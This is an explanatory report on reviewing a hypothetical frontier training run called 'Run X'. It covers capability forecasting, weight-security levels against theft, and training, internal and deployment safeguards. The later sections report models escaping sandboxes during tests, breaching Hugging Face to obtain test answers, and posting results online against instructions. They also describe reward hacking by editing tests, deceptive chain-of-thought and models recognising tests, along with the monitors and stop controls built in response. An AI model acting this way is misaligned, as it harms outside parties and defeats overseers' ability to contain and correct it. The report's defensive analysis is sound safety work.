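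### Whether abilities appear suddenly

All these methods assume that abilities grow along some curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases that appear to violate this assumption. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

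GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On another test, which asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame, but this turned out to be wrong when a later Google model with an ordinary architecture passed the test after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

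Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a task has ten steps and the model has to get every one right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
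| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tester who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes until the chance of getting each step right passed 70%, then a steep rise, while counting correct steps would show steady progress throughout. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, having found that loss on their test questions was already improving while the scores were still flat. But some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to fail, and the improving loss didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks scores begin to improve only once a model's pretraining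 loss falls below a certain value. A scaling law could convert that value into the compute at which the ability appears, but the value is known only after somebody has trained a model that has the ability.

Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, redrew the 2023 graphs and disputed that the abilities had disappeared. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measurements of one small model changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to attribute to scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some sudden abilities but not all.

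Who is right matters less for an approval review than the titles suggest. An attacker gets no benefit from a model that completes eight steps out of ten and then fails, so the useful ability can appear suddenly even if Schaeffer is entirely right. His work offers a way to anticipate it, provided that testers recorded partial progress on earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are starting to measure partial progress by giving partial credit or breaking hard tasks into component skills. If the Run X company's previous model completed none of the ten-step attacks in its tests, the reviewers should ask whether it got each step right 50% or 80% of the time.

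Researchers are also looking for warning signs inside models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked how small open models learn a simple ability, copying a pattern from earlier in a text. In three families of models, a component that the ability depends on formed before the ability appeared. In four of five sets of checkpoints, the component gave earlier warning than a simple threshold on loss, even though the researchers set that threshold in hindsight. Nobody has identified such a component for hacking or weapons work, and the method needs checkpoints from the run itself.

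### Extending trends over time

Forecasters can skip compute entirely and look at how fast the best models have improved. METR does this with time horizons. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that it has timed skilled people doing, and estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time. It then fits an exponential curve to the results against the models' release dates. If the horizon was H₀ at the last test and doubles every T days, the forecast after t days is

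H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

The trend reflects everything developers did to improve their models, whether they used more chips, better methods or longer RL phases. But the doubling time, T, depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Two months later, METR corrected its calculations, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's data but required an 80% success rate, and estimated a doubling time of about four months.

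AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

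Before those two models arrived, AISI had checked whether its estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it could not show that the next two models would depart from the trend. A trend can fit past data closely and still be wrong about the future, and AISI itself warned that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

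The measurements were also reaching their limits. AISI's longest task took a human expert 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and most task lengths were experts' estimates. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. So a company that wants to forecast a threshold eight times further out needs longer tasks as well as a trend to extrapolate.

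AISI also got different results from two versions of the same model. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed two simulated network attacks, one of which no model had completed before. So if a company has kept training a model since it was tested, the test result may already be out of date as a starting point for the next forecast.

### Asking people

Some thresholds don't have a useful test, let alone a trend, so the reviewers have to ask experts. The usual method is to ask a group a precise question, such as "Will this model let a novice complete this laboratory procedure by 1 September?", collect a probability from each person and take the median. Experts can account for things that trend curves leave out, such as a change of training method. They can also help relate test results to harm. The Frontier Model Forum mentions surveys in which specialists and forecasters estimate how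 a demonstrated ability would change the probability of a harmful outcome.

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If an approval review has to be biased, it should overestimate what the model will be able to do. A company could correct for its experts' bias by recording their forecasts before every run and comparing them with the results. OpenAI proposed this in 2023, hoping that registering predictions before large runs would become a common goal.

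Developers' own warnings appear to have a better record. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the High level for biology in its safety framework. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High for biology. It gave a similar warning about cyber abilities in December 2025, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cyber.

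Both warnings came true within about two months, but they are weak evidence that capabilities can be forecast before training. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, without firm proof that either model had crossed the threshold, so the company partly decided the outcome. The lead times were much shorter than a big training run. A company that warns two months before a launch probably has a nearly finished model to examine, unlike reviewers before pretraining.

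### Run X's chance of crossing

Suppose Run X's company defines its cyber threshold by task length. The last model it tested dates from 1 January 2027, and the threshold is eight times that model's task length, or three doublings away. Run X's model will finish its RL phase on 1 September, 243 days later. Dividing 243 days by each doubling time gives the expected number of doublings. All the inputs except the doubling times are invented.

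| Doubling time | Doublings by 1 September |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.0 |
| 89 days | 2.7 |

None of the three trends reaches 3.0, and a careless reviewer might conclude that the model will be safely below the threshold. But each figure is a middle estimate, and the reviewers need to know how likely the model is to do much better. The forecasters choose the four-month trend, with a median of 2.0 doublings, and express their uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. The chance of crossing is

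P = 1 − Φ((3.0 − 2.0) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(1.25) ≈ 11%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the engineers expect a new method to work unusually well and the forecasters raise the median to 2.5, the chance rises to 27%.

The standard deviation of 0.8 is not generous. Within three months, AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which would have raised the 243-day forecast from 1.0 doublings to 1.7. The models that followed also exceeded the new trend.

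The company needs a rule for deciding what to do about an 11% chance, such as "prepare as if the model will cross any threshold that it has more than a 10% chance of crossing". Under this rule, Run X must have the protections that go with the cyber threshold by a deadline, and the reviewers can't approve the run on the grounds that the model will probably stay below that threshold.

Preparing for a crossing that never happens wastes money and time, while failing to prepare for one that does happen could be a disaster. It makes sense to prepare whenever the chance of crossing is greater than the harm from the first mistake divided by the harm from the second. The 10% cut-off therefore implies that the second mistake is ten times as bad as the first. Someone who thought it a hundred times as bad would use 1%, and then even the seven-month trend, with the same standard deviation, would put Run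 X right at the cut-off.

The rule also works as a safety margin. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the chance passes 10% when the median forecast comes within about one doubling of the threshold, so the company prepares whenever it expects the model to manage tasks half as long as the dangerous ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, suggests a margin that doesn't need a probability. Companies would set warning scores on inexpensive tests well below the level of human experts and forecast how much compute would take their models past those scores. They would also repeat the full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold or six months have passed. A fixed score is easier for an outsider to check than a standard deviation but, unlike Caputo and colleagues' safety buffer, it doesn't get stricter when the forecast becomes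 less accurate.

Run X is so close to the 10% cut-off that small choices in the method decide the result. With a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the chance falls to under 8% and the company no longer has to prepare. With 1.0, it rises to 16%. An engineer who wanted to start on 1 March could reasonably argue for 0.7. The company should therefore fix the method and the cut-off before anyone knows the result, or let someone outside the project choose them.

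The largest assumption is that the test on 1 January measured the model's full ability. If the testers gave the model too few tokens or poor tools, and it could manage tasks twice as long as the test showed, then the threshold was only two doublings away and the chance of crossing it would be 50% instead of 11%. No plausible change to the standard deviation would affect the estimate that much, so reviewers with a spare week would do better to retest the old model than to refine the curve.

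The calculation also assumes that task length is a good measure of the danger, that the trend across many companies' models applies to this one, and that sudden jumps don't make large surprises more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A poor measure or an unrepresentative trend could make the 11% estimate too high or too low, but a sudden jump could only make it too low.

The 11% chance applies to the finished model on 1 September. The trends are based on finished models, so they don't show what a June checkpoint will be able to do. The base model will probably be less capable because it won't have been through the RL phase, but a thief could copy it on 29 June and, with enough chips, do the RL phase himself. For weight security, the reviewers should treat the June weights as having the abilities forecast for September.

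## Whether weight security will be ready in time

The reviewers now need to know what level of security the June weights require, how long that security takes to build and whether the company will have it in time. Run X has about an 11% chance of crossing the cyber threshold, which is high enough that the company has to prepare for it.

### Who might take the weights, and how

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights. He needs chips to run the model, and running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. He also needs to know the model's architecture (how its units are arranged), which he may be able to infer from the weights. Building the same model without stealing it takes the data, the training methods and all the chips needed for training.

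RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. A thief can also bribe or blackmail staff, tamper with equipment before it is delivered, or walk into the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods on real targets, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong defences against hackers don't stop a bribed engineer, so a company has to defend against all of these methods.

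At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and that one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and gives each a benchmark, which is a list of the measures experts thought were the minimum for that level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
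| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | multi-factor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, a log of every copy |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | few people with access, software that lets them use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of defence |
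| SL4 | routine operations by leading state hackers | limits on outgoing data built into hardware, weights encrypted even while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best state hackers. A company that says it has reached SL4 is therefore relying on expert opinion about which attackers would fail, because nobody can measure this directly.

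RAND estimated that a company that made weight security a priority could put most of the urgent measures in place within about a year. These include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Almost all of the urgent measures belong to SL2 or SL3. RAND estimated that measures against the most capable states may take around five years, because some of the technology still has to be developed.

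SL4 presumably falls somewhere in between. It includes encrypting the weights while chips are using them, which RAND called the most difficult of its urgent measures, and it may require changes to how data centres are set up. Suppose Run X's company already has SL3 and part of SL4, its safety framework requires full SL4 for a model beyond the cyber threshold, and its engineers expect the rest to take nine months. Nine months looks optimistic given RAND's estimates.

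### Where companies stand

In 2024 a RAND report concluded that nobody could achieve Security Level 5 (SL5) yet. A year later, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, thought that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against them.

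The main effort to change this is the SL5 Task Force, which has over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It published the first version of a standard in March 2026 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Those six months don't include the slowest work, which companies would have to do beforehand and which the standard is meant to identify.

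The standard's *Security Architecture* chapter describes keeping the weights in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on how fast data can leave an enclave are meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. But the *Open Questions* chapter lists the availability of suitable AI chips as unresolved, so a company planning a run for 2027 can't treat SL5 as a fallback.

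Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to grade their security. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the task force, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even the SL2 benchmark. In 2026 the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates are consistent with modest progress over a year, but they come from different observers and neither rests on a published audit. If they are about right, Run X's company is typical at SL3, and reaching SL4 would put it ahead of most of the industry.

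### The date protection is due

Most published company policies require protection for model weights, but they are less exact about when it must be in place. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires appropriate security controls for High-capability models "as they are developed". Under that wording, the controls can't wait until release, but they could start at any point over several months.

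Run X needs SL3 from its first checkpoint because it will quickly overtake the previous model. With the company's newer methods, it can match that model on half the compute, about 10^26 FLOP, which takes the cluster 14 days. It might take a little longer, since a checkpoint saved partway through a run is usually worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. By the end of March, the company will have weights at least as valuable as those it already guards at SL3.

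It is harder to say when SL4 is due. It may be needed before the RL phase ends on 1 September, even though no model will be past the cyber threshold before then. A thief who can do the RL phase himself can also finish pretraining, so he could use weights stolen earlier. Suppose that he has 100,000 chips, half as many as the company, and uses the same methods.

| Weights taken | Days to finish pretraining | Days to repeat the RL phase | Total |
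| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March (day 1) | 238 | 128 | 366 |
| 30 April (day 60) | 120 | 128 | 248 |
| 19 June (day 110) | 20 | 128 | 148 |
| 29 June (day 120) | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 September | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stealing the first checkpoint saves a thief two days over starting from nothing, so protecting it against a state would achieve little. Stealing the April checkpoint saves him four months. A thief who takes the 19 June checkpoint is only 20 days behind one who steals the complete base model, so the end of pretraining is often too late a deadline for weight security. A company that aimed for the end of pretraining on 29 June, and met that date, would still have left several nearly finished copies in weaker storage for weeks.

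The thief could also be quicker than the table suggests if he only wants a hacking tool, because he can train on hacking tasks and skip the rest. He needs to know how the company does its RL, but that may be easier to steal than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this know-how can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen.

This assumes a thief with a great many chips. A gang with 1,000 chips would need 35 years to repeat the RL phase, so only the finished model would be worth stealing. The June weights matter to states and perhaps to large companies, which are the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

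A stricter reviewer could require SL4 before the first checkpoint. This would avoid refitting a cluster of 200,000 chips in the middle of a run, though guards could still be added at any time. But it would delay the run to protect weights that are of little use to a thief at first.

The Run X reviewers decide that SL4 must be complete by 1 July 2027, which is 29 June rounded to the start of the next month. By then the base model will be finished, and the model will start to act with tools. Thiergart argued that companies should treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat, and this one will run on the same cluster as its weights. The reviewers could defend a date in April but would struggle to defend one later than 1 July, and the project should aim to finish well before then.

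### Telling readiness from intention

The SL4 upgrade is still unfinished in mid-February, so the reviewers have to judge work in progress. The security team will have a plan and will probably believe in it, but the reviewers should look for parts of the upgrade that already work and that someone outside the team has tried to break.

One source of evidence is a red team, hired attackers who try to steal the weights with the company's permission. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests what a malicious employee could do. At SL4, testers should actually try to get weights out. Reviewers need to read the test report, because a company could say it passed a penetration test when the testers only spent two weeks attacking its office email system. Reviewers should check whether the cluster was off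 limits, what the team found, and whether it attacked again after the company made repairs.

If testers manage to steal the model weights, the company isn't ready, but their failure is weaker evidence that it is ready, because a state can spend years on a target. Nevo argued that commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced state methods, and wanted US intelligence and military agencies to run quarterly exercises against important AI systems. Even a good private test is better evidence about SL3 than about SL4.

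The number of people who can read or copy the full weights is easier to check. The figure should come from the access control system on the day of the review, because a manager's estimate is likely to leave out administrators, contractors and automated accounts. Contractors are a weakness. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a report that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the case shows that more people can have access than it appears.

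There is no agreed target for how many people should have access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impossible. If 300 researchers can run experiments through an interface that won't release the weights, and 15 people can copy the files, the reviewers should worry most about the 15. If 40 people could copy the files in November and 40 still can, the reviewers should ask why the project hasn't reduced the number.

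Limits on outgoing data are useful because frontier weights take up terabytes. If Run X's weights total 2 terabytes (an invented figure), a thief could copy them in 27 minutes over a link carrying 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allows only 10 megabits a second, the copy takes nearly 19 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The reviewers can test the limit by asking an engineer to send a large harmless file out of the cluster.

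The limit only works if it applies to every way data can leave the cluster, including on disks that someone could carry out. A thief may also be able to compress the weights or take them in pieces. RAND recorded a heated debate about such limits, in which some experts called them an incredibly useful tool and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may be less disruptive during pretraining, when most data flows into the cluster and few people outside it need more than progress figures and an occasional checkpoint.

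An independent audit covers the parts that a red team doesn't attack. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified verification, through audits and reporting, as one of four foundations of an effective system, and found more frequent security gaps where any foundation was weak. The strictest arrangement it described for AI would combine in-person inspections, independent government penetration tests and corrective action plans. An approval review can also require a corrective action plan, which is a dated list of faults and how the company will fix them. Companies are also starting to admit evaluators with access like an employee's, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed as a legal requirement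 and says Anthropic has begun. These evaluators could check the list against the security measures actually in place.

The reviewers should then count the overdue items. Run X's security team has completed all ten items due by mid-February, so the reviewers accept its planned finishing date of 1 October. If it had completed seven and continued at that rate, the nine-month project would take almost 13 months and end in late January 2028. Reviewers should be suspicious of a team that has missed a third of its early deadlines and still reports the original finishing date.

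### Why security projects slip

Some delays come from the physical work. At SL4, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a company has to find special equipment, have it checked and install it in a data centre that is probably busy. The design may also be unsettled. The SL5 standard leaves open whether isolated areas can share power and cooling with the rest of the building, and SL4 projects may well run into similar problems. PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft* reported in May 2026 that researchers were asking federal agencies to speed up technical standards for high-security data centres. Until those standards are ready, each company has to work out much of the design itself.

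Security also slows research, because engineers can no longer copy a checkpoint to another machine, bring a phone into the room or fix something quickly from home. The SL4 and SL5 measures that the experts expected to hurt productivity and culture were also the most controversial, and people tend to postpone controversial measures. Personnel checks also cause delays, because US government security clearances take too long for the AI industry, in Thiergart's view. Nevo added that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that one which spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A manager who has deadlines for both security and the model, but only one spare team, will often assign that team to the model.

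Progress reports can hide these delays. If a company has moved nine of its ten copies of the weights into secure storage, the project is 90% complete, but a thief can still steal the weights from the tenth. The last copies are also the hardest to find, because they tend to be ones nobody recorded, such as a copy an engineer made for a test.

Attackers are improving in the meantime. RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, but it chose the measures for reaching those levels in 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that frontier models can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. A criminal gang with such a model may be capable of attacks that only a state could carry out in 2024, so a company that adopts RAND's measures on schedule may still fall short of SL4. Red teams using current models would show whether the measures are still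 sufficient, but fixing any faults they find would add to the work.

### Run X's three-month gap

The upgrade takes nine months and is due by 1 July 2027, so the reviewers can calculate that it had to begin by 1 October 2026.

| Upgrade begins | Upgrade ends | Compared with 1 July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 2026 | 1 April 2027 | three months to spare |
| 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | just in time |
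| 1 January 2027 (actual) | 1 October 2027 | three months late |

The company began on 1 January, so its upgrade will be three months late even if everything goes well. The company will lack SL4 for the whole RL phase and the first month of internal deployment. The upgrade would appear a month early if measured against the public release on 1 November.

To be on time, the upgrade had to begin by 1 October 2026, but starting that late would have left no room for any of the delays above. Starting on 1 July 2026 would have allowed three months for overruns. That allowance is a judgement, equal to a third of the planned time, and it is not generous given RAND's estimates. Without delays, the earlier start would also have protected the April, May and June checkpoints.

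The review opened on 1 September 2026. If the company had begun the upgrade that day, it would have finished on 1 June, with one month to spare. It waited until January because it wanted better forecasts from its small test models before spending the money. By then only six months were left for nine months of work, so better forecasts could not have helped. To leave a proper margin, the company would have had to start two months before the review opened. A company that runs frontier models every year therefore needs a security plan that doesn't wait for any particular review. RAND similarly advises companies that have to climb several levels in a short time to identify the slowest measures in the higher levels and begin those while they are still working on the lower ones.

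The company can still close the gap by starting the run three months later, though the reviewers will have to weigh the downsides of a delay. Anthropic has postponed pretraining partly to improve weight security. Otherwise, the company needs another way to protect the weights between July and October.

### Stopgaps

A small, highly restricted cluster is the most promising stopgap because a company can secure a few thousand chips much faster than 200,000. Nevo proposed a similar approach at a national level, in which the government would fund pilot facilities that could run models but not pretrain them. In an emergency, these facilities could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

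For Run X, the company could move the finished base model into such a cluster on 29 June, delete every other copy and let testers examine it there. But it couldn't do the RL phase there, because 64 days of RL would take 640 days on 20,000 restricted chips. Running RL on the main cluster would put the weights back in SL3 storage and undo the protection. So the small cluster protects the model only if the company also delays the RL phase until 1 October, which would move the end of the phase from 1 September to December.

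The company can also take some SL4 measures before it finishes the upgrade. It could cut the list of people who can copy weights to a dozen, save fewer checkpoints and delete old ones promptly, and put the limits on outgoing data in place before March. These steps would make theft slower and easier to notice. They would do little against equipment tampered with at the factory or software flaws known only to a state, which are among the threats that separate SL4 from SL3. The red team should attack the stopgaps too, since engineers would be building them in a hurry.

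Neither the shelter nor the early measures fully protect the checkpoints from May and June. The main cluster has to hold them during training, with security at SL3 plus some improvements. A state that copied a checkpoint on 19 June would still have it, whatever the company did on 29 June.

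## Whether the other safeguards will be ready

Weight security protects Run X's model from theft, but it does little to stop the model from attacking other people's computers during training, or to stop a customer from using it to plan a crime. Those risks require other safeguards, which are harder to judge in February because many of them must fit a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Three deadlines

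Run X's training safeguards are due on 29 June 2027, its internal safeguards (the limits on what the model can reach and do inside the company) on 1 September, and its deployment safeguards on 1 November. A company that set a single deadline for all its safeguards would naturally pick the release date, and the model would then use tools for four months with whatever protections happened to exist.

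Safeguards can also be due earlier than expected. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, but one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber abilities. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If testers unexpectedly found in July that Run X's model might have Critical abilities, some safeguards planned for November would be due immediately.

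For each deadline, the reviewers have to separate what the company can demonstrate in February from what it can only promise, and set a later test for each promise.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 is a strong reason for approval reviews to cover training safeguards. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models cheated by escaping OpenAI's isolated environment and breaking into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test.

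Transformer also reports that, the day before announcing the breach, OpenAI disclosed problems with an unreleased model. Among other incidents, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. OpenAI pulled the model back over safety concerns.

Neither case involved a thief or a customer, so weight security and filters on a public product would not have helped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but an RL run also combines a capable model, tools and a reward for a high score. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

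CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

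OpenAI tightened its protections in August. It said the measures were part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable, not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. On 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety documentation on RL runs.

### Training safeguards, due on 29 June

The technical half of OpenAI's guidelines has three parts, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring.

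Alignment training aims to make the model behave as its developers intend, so that the other two parts have less to catch. Much of it consists of not rewarding bad behaviour by accident. Suppose a task asks the model to fix a program until it passes a set of tests, and the model edits the tests instead. If the grader, the software that scores each attempt, checks only whether the program passed, it gives full marks and the training reinforces cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommended using both AI agents and people to clean up the training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

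Run X's reviewers can check some of this in February. The company can run its previous model on a sample of the planned tasks and measure how often it gets full marks by cheating. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a stronger model will find loopholes that the old one missed. The engineers will therefore have to repeat the measurement during the RL phase, and the reviewers should say in February what rate would stop the run.

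OpenAI also advised that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it while still acting harmfully, and the people monitoring the model would lose one of their best sources of evidence. This safeguard is unusually easy to review, because an engineer can read the training code in February and confirm that the graders never receive the reasoning.

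Before Run X, the company can only promise that the new model will behave. Good behaviour in a test means little if the model can tell the test from real use, so OpenAI recommended tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested and setting thresholds that would block further work. Nobody can measure whether Run X's model recognises tests until the model exists.

Containment is easier to demonstrate early. Its main tool is the sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the model can run code without reaching anything outside. OpenAI recommended that companies do a safety analysis, then repeatedly attack their sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs and fix the gaps. It also wanted them to test every service the model could touch during training, including stores of saved web pages. Records of the agents' actions would go in storage that nobody can edit, so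 that a model that broke out could not tamper with the evidence.

In February the strongest available attacker is the previous model, so Run X's company should remove that model's refusals and have it attack the actual sandboxes planned for June, alongside human testers. This finds the ordinary mistakes, but the new model may find more unusual ones, so the company should repeat the attack with a late checkpoint of Run X. The repeat test is risky because the sandbox might fail, but there is no safer way to learn whether the model can break out. It makes sense to run it in a small, separate cluster with nothing valuable nearby.

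Monitoring has to catch whatever gets past the other two. OpenAI wanted live monitoring that catches nearly all real problems and an alert system that can reach someone on call and pause the run automatically. Help Net Security describes the system that OpenAI built in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

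High recall means many false alarms, and the reviewers can work out whether the company has enough people to check them. Suppose Run X's model makes 5 million attempts at tasks a day and one in 10,000 triggers a false alarm that reaches a person (both figures invented). That is 500 alerts a day. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the company needs seven people on duty at all hours. With only three, it would have to keep pausing the run or let alerts wait, and engineers under pressure might make the classifiers less sensitive.

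OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds 20% to the compute used to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. If the model's attempts at tasks account for 70% of Run X's RL compute (also an invented figure), monitoring adds 14% to the total, and the phase lasts 73 days instead of 64. A schedule that still shows the phase ending on 1 September probably doesn't include monitoring.

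Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July with the new safeguards in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had expanded the system after the breach, so it already knew what sort of behaviour the system had to catch.

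A more informative test came in September, when containment failed and a model in training got onto the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. Run X's company can time a similar drill on its own cluster in February, using the old model.

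In July there were 30 hours to spare. A faster model might leave much less time, and then even a good alert would arrive too late unless the system paused the run automatically.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called OpenAI's list a good one to aspire to but doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He most wanted OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it. That would be useful to the Run X reviewers. If the previous model tried to leave its sandbox 40 times and failed every time, a record of successful escapes would read zero, and the reviewers would be depending entirely on walls that the new model will be better at climbing.

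Outsiders can check some of these safeguards too. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring on its largest RL run. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it.

### What the guidelines leave out

OpenAI's senior staff have to approve the documentation for an RL run, but the guidelines require no documentation for pretraining. That is partly reasonable, because a model that is only learning to predict text has no tools to misuse. But a company could follow the guidelines fully and still make several important decisions without any safety documentation.

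One is the choice of data. A base model learns from the text its engineers give it, so if they want to leave out, say, detailed laboratory methods for dangerous viruses, they have to do it before 1 March. Removing the knowledge afterwards is much harder, and repeating the run would take another 120 days. Mathur reports that Anthropic is strengthening its pretraining data and RL environments to improve its models' alignment. Run X's reviewers can examine the data filters in February, since the data already exist.

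Testing during pretraining creates another gap, because testers can't properly measure the hacking ability of the 9 June checkpoint without giving it tools. The Hugging Face breach happened during this kind of test. Run X's containment and monitoring therefore need to be ready by 9 June, 20 days before the RL phase. OpenAI's own monitoring rule applies to evaluations with tools as well as to RL training.

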